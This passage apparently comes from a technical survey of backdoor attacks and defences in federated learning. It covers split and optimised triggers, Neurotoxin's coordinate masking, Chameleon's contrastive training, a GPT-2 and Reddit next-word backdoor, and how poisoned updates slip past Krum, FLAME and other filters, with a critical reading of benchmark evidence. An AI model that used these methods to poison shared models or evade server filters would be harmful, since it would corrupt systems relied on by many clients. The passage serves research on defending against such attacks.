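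Lian and colleagues also repeated the staged attack of Xie and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with scaled updates in four separate rounds. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger did 8.5 points better than one attacker who had sent a single update, which agrees with the original finding. But four attackers with the full trigger did 22.8 points better than that single attacker, and one attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of those four. Most of the advantage Xie and colleagues reported therefore came from sending more poisoned updates.

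A model trained on separate pieces of a trigger learns several triggers that partly work on their own. Lian and colleagues found that the best single piece reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's ASR in such models, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. They also found that Xie and colleagues' example, an image of a 4 that the model still read as a 4 with any one piece but as a 2 with all four, is not typical. A defence tested only on the full trigger could therefore miss a piece that still works. But when Lian and colleagues repaired backdoored models with Neural Cleanse, no piece kept working after the full trigger had stopped working.

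The results conflict on where to put the pieces. Xie and colleagues found that the attack failed with one piece in each corner of the image, and suggested that the network's local filters could not connect pieces so far apart. In Lian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, moving the pieces to the corners raised the split trigger's ASR after 100 honest rounds from 43.6% to about 72%, 16.6 points above the full trigger in the same positions. If each piece works on its own, the network doesn't have to connect them. However, the experiments also differ in that Xie and colleagues used a few scaled updates, while Lian and colleagues used repeated unscaled ones. On small networks for digits and clothing images, Lian and colleagues' corner version also did badly, finishing the attack about 63 points below the full trigger.

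Splitting the trigger also did not help attackers get past the filters that Lian and colleagues tested. Under three robust aggregation rules on CIFAR-10, the full trigger had an ASR of 9.4% to 27.7% and the split trigger had 3.0% to 8.8%. Lian and colleagues did not test FoolsGold, so the large difference that Xie and colleagues found with that defence has still not been checked with equal numbers of attackers.

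### Triggers optimised against the model

An attacker can compute a trigger that suits the model instead of choosing a pattern in advance. Every selected client receives the current shared model, so a malicious client can adjust the trigger's pixels step by step until the model tends to assign triggered images to the target class. The client then trains on those images as usual.

According to Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, earlier attacks of this kind worked almost perfectly on the attacker's own model but much less well on the shared model after averaging. The attacker cannot predict how honest clients will change the shared model. Zhang and colleagues therefore prepare for a particularly bad case, in which the server knows the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. The attacker looks for the trigger δ that minimises

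E[ L(x ⊕ δ, ỹ; θ) + λ · L(x ⊕ δ, ỹ; θ′) ]

where θ′ is the model, starting from θ, that minimises

E[ L(x ⊕ δ, y; θ′) ]

Here x is one of the attacker's images, y is its correct label, and x ⊕ δ is the image with the trigger added. The target class is ỹ, L is the classification loss, and E is the average over the attacker's data. The shared model is θ, and θ′ is a copy trained to classify triggered images correctly. The first term favours a trigger that works on the current model, and the second favours one that still works after that training. The weight λ sets the balance between them.

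The attacker alternates between the two goals, taking several steps to improve the trigger against both models and then one step to train θ′ to ignore it, and repeats this on new batches of data. It then adds the trigger to a quarter of its training images, changes their labels, trains its local model and sends the update without scaling.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, and the server picked ten per round. The attack lasted 100 rounds late in training, so a single malicious client would take part about ten times. With one malicious client and clipping, the ASR was 99.75%, while none of four earlier attacks exceeded 13.9%. The trigger was a 5 × 5 pixel square in the upper left corner. Sizes from 3 × 3 to 10 × 10 made a difference of at most 1.75 points under clipping. Across twelve aggregation rules, the attack reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.28 points.

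The model that learns to forget the trigger seems to contribute little to these figures. When Zhang and colleagues varied λ, including setting it to 0, which removes the second term, the ASR under clipping changed by only 0.5 points. Without that term, the formula is the same as the one they give for earlier optimised attacks. They also criticise those attacks for keeping the local model very close to the shared one, which weakens the backdoor, and this may explain more of the gap. The second term could still affect how long the backdoor lasts.

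Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *IBA*, replace the fixed pattern with a generator, a neural network that produces a different faint pattern for each image. The triggered image is

T(x) = x + G(x), with ‖G(x)‖∞ ≤ ε

where G is the generator. The condition means that no pixel changes by more than ε. A limit on the total change would let the generator concentrate the trigger in a few pixels, which defences such as Neural Cleanse could find more easily. On grey digits, people usually can't see the difference if ε is below 0.01.

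The attack has two phases. In the first, the malicious client trains honestly and sends clean updates, so there is no poisoned update to detect. Meanwhile, it trains the generator to alter images so that its local model assigns them to the target class. In the second phase, it also trains the local model on the altered images, giving ordinary and backdoor errors equal weight, and starts sending poisoned updates. It retrains the generator from time to time to keep up with the shared model.

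The attacker starts with a large ε because the generator learns a strong pattern more easily. In the second phase, the attacker reduces ε each round to make the pattern harder to see, stopping at a chosen minimum. If ε started at 0.10 and fell by 5% per round, it would be about 0.06 after ten rounds and would reach a minimum of 0.03 after 24.

Nguyen and colleagues designed the attack for a single malicious client that takes part at regular intervals. The client changes only the weights that honest training rarely alters, so that the backdoor lasts longer. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) also use a trigger generator in *FTA*. They argue that clipping and trigger reconstruction can easily catch attacks that use one pattern for every image.

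### Natural triggers as a harder test

*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) considers an attacker who can only stand in front of a camera, and so cannot use a generator. It uses objects that fit the scene as triggers. In the experiments, a hair-colour classifier gives the wrong answer for people in black sunglasses, and a traffic-sign classifier misreads stop signs that have a small blue cap symbol above them.

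The attacker makes the training examples with an image-editing model, giving it a photograph, an instruction such as "add black sunglasses to this person" and, if needed, the area to change. The rest of the picture stays the same. Herath and colleagues removed edits with visible flaws by hand and tested the backdoor on images of people and signs not used to make training triggers.

The malicious clients train with a four-part loss. One part keeps ordinary images correctly classified, and another moves triggered images to the target class. A third pushes apart the network's internal representations of the edited and unedited versions of an image, and the fourth keeps the local model close to the shared one. Herath and colleagues report high attack success rates and little loss of clean accuracy when 10% to 20% of clients are malicious, under both plain averaging and four robust aggregation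 rules.

They argue that most evaluations use patches that look nothing like the rest of the data, which makes the poisoned updates easier to separate from honest ones. A defence that passes such a test may fail against a more natural trigger. Their results support this warning, since a single natural trigger that gets through shows that passing a patch test doesn't guarantee safety. The results don't show that natural triggers are harder to filter in general. Their baseline attack lacks the extra loss terms, so the comparison cannot isolate the trigger's effect.

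Natural triggers also have disadvantages for the attacker. Honest clients may have correctly labelled photographs of people in sunglasses, and Wang and colleagues found that such examples weaken a backdoor. People will also set off the backdoor by accident, which makes discovery more likely. The attacker cannot adjust the trigger's pixels to suit the classifier, because the editing model adds the object in a separate step.

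### Better triggers need smaller changes to the weights

An arbitrary patch usually doesn't push an unpoisoned model's predictions towards the target class, so poisoned training has to create the whole association between the patch and that class. An optimised trigger already moves images towards the target class before any poisoning, so the weights have to change less. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' bound on the weight change, which shrinks as the adversarial alteration still needed to cause the error gets smaller.

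Fang and Chen use this trade-off in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023). Their attacker flips the signs of a small proportion of the model's weights and optimises the trigger together with local training, instead of training on a fixed pattern and scaling up the result.

A strong enough trigger works without any change to the model's weights, which makes it a universal adversarial perturbation. A high ASR for an optimised trigger therefore doesn't show how much of the effect comes from poisoning. Measuring the same trigger's ASR on an unpoisoned model would show this, and Gu and colleagues took that measurement for the yellow square on traffic signs. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues compare poisoned and unpoisoned models on clean accuracy but not on ASR, so part of the 99.75% ASR may not come from poisoning.

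## How long a backdoor lasts after the attacker leaves

Training usually continues after an attacker stops taking part, and honest updates then tend to erase the backdoor. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who knew when training would end could poison only the last few steps. Without that knowledge, the attacker needs a backdoor that survives an unknown number of honest rounds.

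### Why honest training erases a backdoor

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains why backdoors fade using one that changes only a single weight. Suppose the attacker has raised that weight from 0.50 to 0.80. If the weight also matters for the ordinary task, honest clients will probably push it back towards the value that suits their data over the following rounds. No remaining client trains on triggered images with the attacker's label, so nothing pushes the weight back up. Neural networks often lose an earlier task in this way when they train only on a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

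How long a backdoor lasts depends partly on which classes the honest clients' data contain. Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, used model replacement to plant a backdoor that labelled cars in front of vertically striped walls as birds, then removed particular classes from the honest clients' data. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed ordinary cars, which look like the triggered images but have the correct label, and faded sooner when they removed birds, the target class. Removing other classes made little difference.

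How quickly a backdoor fades also depends on how honest clients train. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, noticed that in the original tests of A3FL, the optimised-trigger attack, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When they reran the attack with a constant rate, the number of rounds for which the ASR stayed above 50% fell by up to 79%, though clean accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%. With well-chosen learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of local passes, they cut the number of rounds by up to 98.6% without any defence, while clean accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. A backdoor may therefore last a long time partly because honest clients are training slowly.

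### Measuring persistence

The usual measure is the lifespan. Dai and Li define it as

L(γ) = max{t : ASR(t) > γ} − t₀

where t₀ is the round in which the attack ends and γ is a chosen threshold, often 50%. The lifespan is the number of rounds until the ASR is above the threshold for the last time. Seddik and colleagues instead stop counting when the ASR first falls below the threshold.

Suppose the ASR in the eight rounds after an attack is 90%, 70%, 45%, 55%, 30%, 30%, 30% and 20%, and stays low afterwards. The ASR first falls below a 50% threshold in round 3, but the formula gives a lifespan of 4 rounds. With a 25% threshold, the lifespan is 7 rounds. A backdoor that loses most of its strength at once and then lingers can therefore look short-lived or durable, depending on the threshold.

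### Neurotoxin: using the weights that honest clients leave alone

Neurotoxin relies on the fact that most of the size of an honest update usually comes from a small share of the model's coordinates, meaning its individual weights. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker takes the last round's change to the shared model, g, as an estimate of what honest clients will change next, and finds the k% of coordinates where g is largest in absolute value. Call this set S.
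2. The attacker trains on poisoned data, but sets the gradient to zero on every coordinate in S at each training step.
3. It sends the resulting update, which leaves the coordinates in S unchanged.

If p is the gradient on the poisoned data, the attacker uses

p̃ᵢ = 0 if i is in S, and p̃ᵢ = pᵢ otherwise

Zhang, Panda and colleagues describe this as adding one line of code to an existing attack. The example below masks two of five coordinates and, for simplicity, applies the mask once to the whole update.

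| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last round's change, g | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| Attacker's change before masking | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Attacker's change after masking | 0 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |

If honest clients repeat last round's change, they will move coordinate 1 by 0.40, twice as far as the attacker wanted. They will move coordinate 3 by only 0.01, so most of the attacker's change there survives. But masking also reduces the norm of the attacker's update from 0.37 to 0.19, and the backdoor has to fit into the three remaining coordinates.

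Zhang, Panda and colleagues tested the attack on ten tasks: next-word prediction on Reddit with two models, two kinds of sentiment analysis, and six image tasks. The server clipped updates in every experiment. In most experiments, it picked ten clients per round, one of which was malicious during the attack. After 40 attack rounds on Reddit, one backdoor had a 50% lifespan of 67 rounds with masking and 11 without. Masking raised the lifespan from 116 to 279 rounds on ordinary images from CIFAR-10, and from 943 to 1,723 on CIFAR-100.

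The gain depends on how many coordinates the attacker masks. The next table gives 50% lifespans, in rounds, for three sets of Reddit trigger sentences after 80 attack rounds.

| Coordinates masked | Sentences about nationalities | Sentences about skin colour | Sentences about roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 78 | 124 |
| 1% | 131 | 120 | 302 |
| 5% | 197 | 123 | 235 |
| 15% | 132 | 22 | 51 |
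| 45% | 6 | 1 | 16 |

Masking a few per cent helps in all three cases, but masking 45% ruins the attack because the backdoor becomes too hard to learn with the remaining coordinates.

Two further measurements support the explanation. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Panda and colleagues estimated how sharply the backdoor's loss curves when the weights change, using the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. This eigenvalue was 899 without masking and 210 with it, so small changes to the weights should damage the masked backdoor less. Random noise, which affects all coordinates, hurt Neurotoxin more than the plain attack. In one Reddit experiment, noise cut the backdoor's lifespan from 70 to 41 rounds with masking and from 17 to 13 without it.

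Masking brought little benefit on the language model GPT-2 or on film reviews, where the plain attack already worked very well. In later tests by Dai and Li, Neurotoxin lasted longer than a plain attack on seven of ten image backdoors, sometimes only slightly. For Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks, Neurotoxin lasted 75 rounds and the plain attack lasted 336, although Zhang, Panda and colleagues had found that masking doubled the lifespan of the same kind of backdoor. The two studies used different numbers of clients and different thresholds, which may explain part of the conflict.

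### Choosing the weights from a longer history, or layer by layer

One round's change is a noisy predictor of honest clients' later updates. In IBA, the attack with a trigger generator, the malicious client instead computes gradients on its own clean data and averages them over all the rounds it has joined. It then changes only the k% of coordinates with the smallest values. Nguyen and colleagues found that, with the IBA trigger, the ASR fell faster using Neurotoxin's selection method than using IBA's.

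Nguyen and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison with the split-trigger attack DBA. One IBA client and four DBA clients took part every ten rounds and then left. After 250 honest rounds on CIFAR-10, IBA's ASR had fallen from 87.5% to 83.2%, and DBA's from 69.6% to 42.6%. The attacks differ in their triggers as well as in the weights they change, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of choosing which weights to change. Part of IBA's ASR may also not come from poisoning, and honest training might not remove that part.

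*SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2024) also chooses which layers of a language model to attack. It first tests which layers can carry a backdoor, then leaves the others unchanged and masks the busiest coordinates within the chosen layers. In a recurrent network, the backdoor lasted longest when the attacker masked 80% of one layer that processes the input and nothing in the layer that carries context from earlier words. An attacker can therefore mask a far larger share of one layer than Neurotoxin could mask of a whole model, provided another layer is left unmasked.

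### Chameleon: separating triggered images from their look-alikes

Chameleon changes how the model represents triggered images. If the model gives a triggered image, such as a car in front of a striped wall, almost the same embedding as any other car, honest clients' training on cars will also undo the backdoor. The attacker therefore tries to move the embeddings of triggered images away from their original class and towards the target class.

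The malicious client trains in two stages. It first trains the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into an embedding, with a contrastive loss. For image i, the basic form is

−(1/|S(i)|) Σₛ log [ exp(zᵢ · zₛ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) ]

Here z is an embedding scaled to length one, S(i) contains the images with the same label as i, the index s runs over S(i), and a runs over all images except i. The constant τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is low when images with the same label have similar embeddings and images with different labels have dissimilar ones. Because the attacker labelled the triggered cars as birds, training moves their embeddings towards those of real birds and away from those of cars. An extra weight makes the target class count for more. In the second stage, the client freezes the encoder and trains only the final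 classifier.

Dai and Li tested Chameleon with 100 clients, ten per round, and clipping. Its backdoor for cars in front of striped walls had a 50% lifespan of 1,106 rounds, compared with 216 for Neurotoxin and 205 for a plain attack. For the Southwest planes, Chameleon lasted 339 rounds, barely longer than the plain attack's 336. Honest clients have few images that resemble these planes, so there is less conflict for Chameleon to remove.

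### Sparse and continuous attacks on video surveillance

In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) studied four agencies that jointly train a model to detect crimes and accidents in surveillance videos. One agency is malicious and wants the model to classify such events as normal when the footage is dark. It keeps its update only on the 5% to 25% of coordinates that change least, and multiplies those values by 1.5. It poisons throughout the attack phase in the continuous attack and intermittently in the sparse attack.

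They trained with plain FedAvg and with FedProx, which adds a penalty to each client's loss for moving away from the shared model. The table averages their results over five mask sizes. "Settled" means the ASR fell below 25% and, by their measure, stayed there.

| Attack and training rule | Peak ASR | Fall in clean accuracy (points) | Rounds at 50% ASR or more | Rounds at 25% ASR or more | Rounds until settled below 25% |
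|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, FedAvg | 56.7% | 1.7 | 3 | 336 | 120 |
| Continuous, FedAvg | 77.1% | 7.5 | 8 | 301 | 82 |
| Sparse, FedProx | 54.2% | 1.0 | 2 | 308 | 119 |
| Continuous, FedProx | 72.6% | 4.2 | 6 | 316 | 136 |

The continuous attack reached a higher peak but reduced clean accuracy more, so an operator would notice it more easily. The evidence that sparse poisoning lasts longer is weak. Under FedAvg, the sparse attack took an average of 120 rounds to settle and the continuous attack took 82, but this difference comes from the smallest mask, where they took 250 and 53 rounds. Across the other four mask sizes, the averages were 88 and 89.

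Kaur and colleagues report that the sparse attack's success rate (ASR) under FedAvg stayed above 25% for an average of 336 rounds, but this figure is the total number of rounds above 25%, including non-consecutive ones. The ASR had settled after 120 rounds on average, so it must often have risen above 25% again later. At the 50% threshold used in Neurotoxin's tests, the same backdoor was effective for only about three rounds.

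A threshold of 25% is also hard to interpret here, because even a detector without a backdoor will miss some events in dark footage. The counts are not adjusted for these misses, so the backdoor may account for only part of the 336 rounds. The experiment also did not include an attack without masking, so it cannot show whether masking prolonged the backdoor.

FedProx slightly lowered the peak ASR but did not make the backdoor fade sooner, and the continuous attack took longer to settle with it. Dai and Li also found longer lifespans with FedProx in five of six comparisons. In one of the five, Chameleon's lifespan rose from 661 to 1,522 rounds. This is probably because the penalty also limits honest clients' updates, so they undo the attacker's changes more slowly. A malicious client that controls its own training can leave the penalty out.

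### The room these methods need

Attacks that select weights need ones that honest clients seldom change but that still affect the output on triggered inputs. Neurotoxin fails at 45% masking because too few such weights remain. Chameleon doesn't select weights, but it needs a trainable encoder that is flexible enough to separate triggered images from similar honest ones without harming performance on the ordinary task.

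All of these methods therefore depend on a parameter space large enough to contain directions that honest clients seldom use. Masking 5% of the 120 million weights in the GPT-2 model that Zhang, Panda and colleagues attacked would still leave 114 million. But a large model doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will last. When Dai and Li moved from the image classifier VGG16 to the deeper VGG19, the lifespan of Chameleon's backdoor fell from 2,050 to 731 rounds and that of Neurotoxin's from 530 to 489.

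## How servers filter updates, and how far the evidence on classifiers can be trusted

Clipping does little against unscaled poisoned updates, so other defences use an update's position relative to the rest, its direction, or the behaviour of the resulting model. Each works only if malicious clients differ from honest ones in the property the server measures.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each weight in the model and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean, as Shejwalkar and colleagues define it, drops the m largest and m smallest values for each weight and averages the rest, where m is the number of malicious clients in the round.

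Krum compares whole updates. If n clients take part and the server expects at most f of them to be malicious, the score of client i's update uᵢ is

s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to uᵢ. The server keeps the update with the lowest score and throws away all the others. In Multi-Krum, the server repeats the selection on the remaining updates and averages the ones it has selected.

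Suppose a model has two weights and five clients send the changes below, in hundredths. Client E is malicious and has scaled up its update. With n = 5 and f = 1, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest updates.

| Client | Change to weight 1 | Change to weight 2 | Two nearest | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | B, C | 34 + 40 = 74 |
| B | 13 | 15 | D, A | 25 + 34 = 59 |
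| C | 4 | 22 | A, B | 40 + 130 = 170 |
| D | 17 | 18 | B, A | 25 + 53 = 78 |
| E (malicious) | 100 | −80 | D, B | 16,493 + 16,594 = 33,087 |

The average of the four honest updates is (11, 18.75). Plain averaging over all five gives (28.8, −1), so E more than doubles the change to the first weight and turns the change to the second slightly negative. The median is (13, 18), and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values for each weight, is about (13.3, 17.7). Krum selects B's update, (13, 15).

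But Krum discards three of the four honest updates. In the attack-free comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues in which clipping did not reduce accuracy, plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6%, Multi-Krum 86.2%, the median 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Krum and Multi-Krum are also slow, because the server has to compare every pair of updates. A round with 5,000 clients needs about 12.5 million comparisons, each over all the weights in the model.

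### FoolsGold, FLTrust and FLAME

FoolsGold assumes that clients working for the same attacker send similar updates because they share a goal. The server measures the cosine similarity between clients' updates and gives less weight to clients whose updates are very similar. This defense doesn't need an honest majority, but the comparison doesn't expose a lone attacker, because no other client is working toward the same goal.

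In FLTrust, the server has a small clean dataset of its own and trains on it in every round to get a reference update u₀. Each client's weight in the average is proportional to

max(0, cos(uᵢ, u₀))

and the server first rescales every update to the length of u₀. If the reference update in the example were (12, 16), E's update would point slightly away from it and get a weight of zero. Dao and colleagues object that a server with clean data contradicts the privacy premise of federated learning.

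Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combine three steps:

1. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of submitted models and groups them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points. It accepts only a cluster that contains more than half of the clients, and excludes every model outside it.
2. It clips the remaining updates to S, the median norm of all the updates, including those it has excluded.
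3. It averages them and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation λS.

Honest updates usually shrink as training goes on, and the clipping limit shrinks with them. The factor λ comes from differential privacy and equals (1/ε)√(2 ln(1.25/δ)), where smaller ε and δ mean stronger privacy and more noise. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model with enough of this noise is free of backdoors. They prove that filtering and clipping reduce the noise required, but only for linear models, and they rely on experiments for neural networks.

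The clustering step isn't supposed to catch every poisoned model. In one test on network traffic from household devices, 80 of 200 clients were malicious. Each malicious client used a different share of poisoned data so that their models would fill the gap between the honest and malicious groups. The ASR was 100% with clustering alone and 0% when clipping and noise were added.

### BackdoorIndicator and CRFL

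In BackdoorIndicator, the server prepares for a round by training the shared model to give chosen labels to some images unrelated to the task. Honest training tends to erase these labels, while training a backdoor tends to preserve them because triggered images also lie outside the ordinary data. The server therefore rejects any client's model that still gives the chosen labels after local training.

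In *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the server clips the weights of the whole shared model to a fixed norm after averaging and adds Gaussian noise, without trying to identify malicious clients. At the end of training, it makes multiple noisy copies of the model and gives each test input the label that most copies predict. The method can then certify that the attackers' changes to their training data, up to a calculated size, would not have altered that label.

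The certificate requires the winning label to be clearly ahead. The server estimates each label's share of the votes from the M copies, and subtracts a margin from the winner's share and adds it to the runner-up's:

margin = √( ln(1/a) / 2M )

Here a is the accepted probability of error. With 1,000 copies and a = 0.001, the margin is about 5.9 percentage points. If 80% of the copies predict "stop" and 15% predict "speed limit", the adjusted shares are 74.1% and 20.9%, so the server can issue a certificate. If the first adjusted share did not exceed the second, the server would abstain.

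The proof assumes that the malicious clients all attack in the same round with scaled updates and behave honestly in every other round, so it doesn't cover the repeated, unscaled attacks that clipping also fails to stop. The noise also lowers accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, CRFL reached 64.1% accuracy, 22.5 points below plain averaging.

### What the filters take for granted

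The median, Krum and FLAME require an honest majority among the clients in each round. If three of the five clients in the example were malicious and sent the same values, the median would equal those values. Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 25% to 60% and found that FLAME worked only below 50%.

Most filters also work only if the attack produces a visible anomaly and honest clients resemble one another. Suppose C in the example is an honest client with unusual data and sends (−30, 60), while E plants its backdoor with a small, unscaled update of (15, 17). E's Krum score is now 13, the lowest of the five, and C's is 7,074. The server would discard C's honest update and use E's malicious one as the entire change to the shared model. The median would still be (13, 18), which reflects nothing the model could have learned from C's data.

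FoolsGold has the opposite weakness, in that it penalises honest clients whose data are alike. When Nguyen and colleagues tested it against constrain-and-scale, FoolsGold reduced the ASR to 0% on Reddit, where every user writes differently. On CIFAR-10, where each client had a random set of images, the ASR stayed at 100%. To choose between Krum and FoolsGold, an operator would have to know how much the clients' data differ, but the server cannot look at the data.

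FLAME's clustering also stopped detecting poisoned models when Nguyen and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 client images mostly from one class. The noise still kept the ASR at 0%, but it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

### Filtering when the server cannot see single updates

Nearly all these filters need to examine each client's update, but an update can reveal information about the client's training data, such as whether it included a particular record. Secure aggregation hides individual updates for this reason.

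In a common form of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have updates of 0.06, −0.03 and 0.12. Clients 1 and 2 share the number 0.40, clients 2 and 3 share 0.90, and clients 3 and 1 share 0.25. In each pair, the client named first adds the number.

| Client | True update | Masks | What the server receives |
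|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | +0.40 − 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2 | −0.03 | −0.40 + 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.90 + 0.25 | −0.53 |
| Sum | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

The server learns the correct sum but cannot work out each client's update from the three numbers it receives, so it cannot use them to compute a median, a Krum score or a cluster. It can still clip the averaged model and add noise, as in CRFL. It could also ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client that controls its own software can ignore the request.

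Nguyen and colleagues avoid this conflict by adding a second server. Each client splits every weight into two random-looking numbers that add up to the true value, for example 0.12 into 0.75 and −0.63, and sends one to each server. The servers carry out FLAME's steps together, using a cryptographic protocol in which neither sees a complete update. HDBSCAN needed too much computation to run this way, so they replaced it with a simpler clustering algorithm. Updates stay private only if the two servers don't share what they receive.

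### How much the estimate of realistic attackers settles

Shejwalkar and colleagues make the best-known case that federated learning is safer than the research suggests. They consider 0.1% of clients a realistic limit for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. At those limits, with no defence, data poisoning lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning lowered it to 82.9%. With clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack at these shares lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point on any of three datasets.

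The main reason is that the server rarely picks a malicious client. Their handwriting experiment had 34,000 clients, and the server picked 50 of them for each of 500 rounds. If an attacker controlled 0.1% of the clients, the server would pick a malicious client about 25 times during training. With 0.01%, that would happen two or three times.

The figures for undefended systems should be read with caution. Shejwalkar and colleagues score an attack by the best accuracy the model reaches in any round, so if an attacker ruins the model late in training, its earlier accuracy still counts. The paper also gives conflicting results for handwriting. Its introduction reports losses of 2 points from data poisoning and 10 from model poisoning, while its results section reports about 5 and 2, respectively.

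More importantly, all their attacks were untargeted, and they acknowledge that backdoors behave differently. They report in an appendix that changing labels can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, whereas an untargeted attack that changes labels has no effect even on an unprotected system. Their finding that defences that need little computation are enough therefore does not extend to backdoors, but their limits on the share of devices an attacker can control do, because those limits follow from the cost of taking over devices.

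Dao and colleagues tested backdoors directly, but they made 10% of clients malicious. That share is a hundred times the realistic limit for data poisoning on phones, although in a federation of 20 hospitals it would mean only two attackers. Their results are therefore a stress test for mobile systems and closer to a plausible worst case for small federations.

### What standardised testing changed

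Dao and colleagues built the BackFed benchmark because published results were hard to compare. Earlier studies divided the data with Dirichlet parameters of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. Some let the attacker take part once, some at fixed intervals and some in every round of the attack.

They also found errors in the published code. The code for A3FL, which optimises its trigger against the model, allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and the attack became much weaker when they corrected this. Most programs added the trigger after rescaling the image for the network, although a real attacker can only change the image itself. Neurotoxin's code trained and tested the backdoor on the same data. In a later version of the benchmark, Dao and colleagues report that most attacks need so much extra computation that a server could exclude them by setting a time limit.

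The next table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 for the repeated, unscaled attack that clipping failed to stop. The ASR is again averaged over the last 30 rounds, with α = 0.5. In IBA, a generator makes a faint pattern for each image.

| Defence | Fixed pattern | Rare inputs | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Median | 59.5% | 50.7% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 57.3% | 100% | 100% |
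| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 14.5% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6% | 24.4% | 17.2% | 100% |

Several defences did worse than plain averaging. A filter that removes honest clients and misses the attacker increases the attacker's share of the average. If it removes four of nine honest clients and keeps the one attacker, the attacker's weight rises from a tenth to a sixth. FLAME removed 39.3% of updates in rounds without any attacker.

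The server's learning rate may also explain part of the difference. With plain averaging, the fixed-pattern backdoor lasted 263 rounds after the attack. With the trimmed mean, it reached a higher ASR but lasted only 20 rounds. Dao and colleagues also saw a stronger backdoor that faded sooner when they raised the learning rate under plain averaging.

Krum performs best against fixed patterns, but its results depend on the attack and the data. When all the malicious clients attacked in a single round with scaled updates, Krum's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 75.8%, because the scaled updates were close to one another. The trimmed mean, which had failed against the repeated attack, limited the ASR of this single-round attack to 0.8%. On FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset divided by writer, the repeated attack with rare inputs reached an ASR of 96.5% under Krum.

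The results for Multi-Krum overstate how well it would work in practice, because Dao and colleagues told the server how many updates in each round were malicious. In rounds without an attacker that number was zero, so Multi-Krum removed nothing and raised no false alarms. Even with this help, it did badly on FEMNIST. Only 26.3% of the updates it removed in the fixed-pattern attack were malicious, and 2.1% in the attack with rare inputs. Removing updates at random would have given about 10%, so the poisoned updates with rare inputs looked more typical than the honest ones.

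BackdoorIndicator caught malicious updates mostly by rejecting nearly all updates. On CIFAR-10 it caught more than 93% of the malicious updates in most of the attacks, but at most 14% of the updates it flagged were malicious. In rounds without an attacker, it flagged 99.1% of honest updates.

No filter had any effect on IBA. Dao and colleagues attribute this to a breakdown in detection, but their figures show that Multi-Krum removed 81.8% of the malicious updates in that experiment and the ASR was still 100%. The better explanation is that IBA's trigger worked partly as a universal adversarial perturbation, an effect that doesn't come from the updates and so can't be removed by filtering them. On CIFAR-10, the trigger already had an ASR of up to 60% before the attacker had poisoned anything.

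The benchmark also reverses the ranking in the original FLAME paper. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues reported an ASR of 0% for FLAME and 100% for Krum, whereas BackFed's fixed-pattern test found 84.2% for FLAME and 5.1% for Krum. Nguyen and colleagues used constrain-and-scale with 20% of clients malicious and data spread almost evenly, while Dao and colleagues used unscaled poisoning with uneven data. Dao and colleagues also give FLAME's noise level only in their published code, although much of the defence's effect comes from that noise. Both results may be correct, but they do not support a general claim that one defence is better.

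Some claims about attacks also changed. Xie and colleagues had found that splitting a trigger among clients made it stronger. Dao and colleagues picked clients at random and kept the number of trigger pixels the same. The split trigger then had an ASR of 37.8% on CIFAR-10, about 20 points below the fixed pattern, and 0.2% on FEMNIST. The persistence of Neurotoxin and Chameleon depended on whether the malicious clients all trained on the same data, which earlier studies had mostly ignored. On FEMNIST, rare inputs produced a stronger backdoor than a fixed pattern, with a lifespan of 198 rounds compared with 48. On CIFAR-10 they did worse, and their ASR was below 50% as soon as the attack ended.

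The defences lower accuracy even when nobody attacks: in training from scratch, plain averaging reached 74.8%, the trimmed mean 70.8%, the median 54.1% and FoolsGold 10.2%.

### Federations without a server

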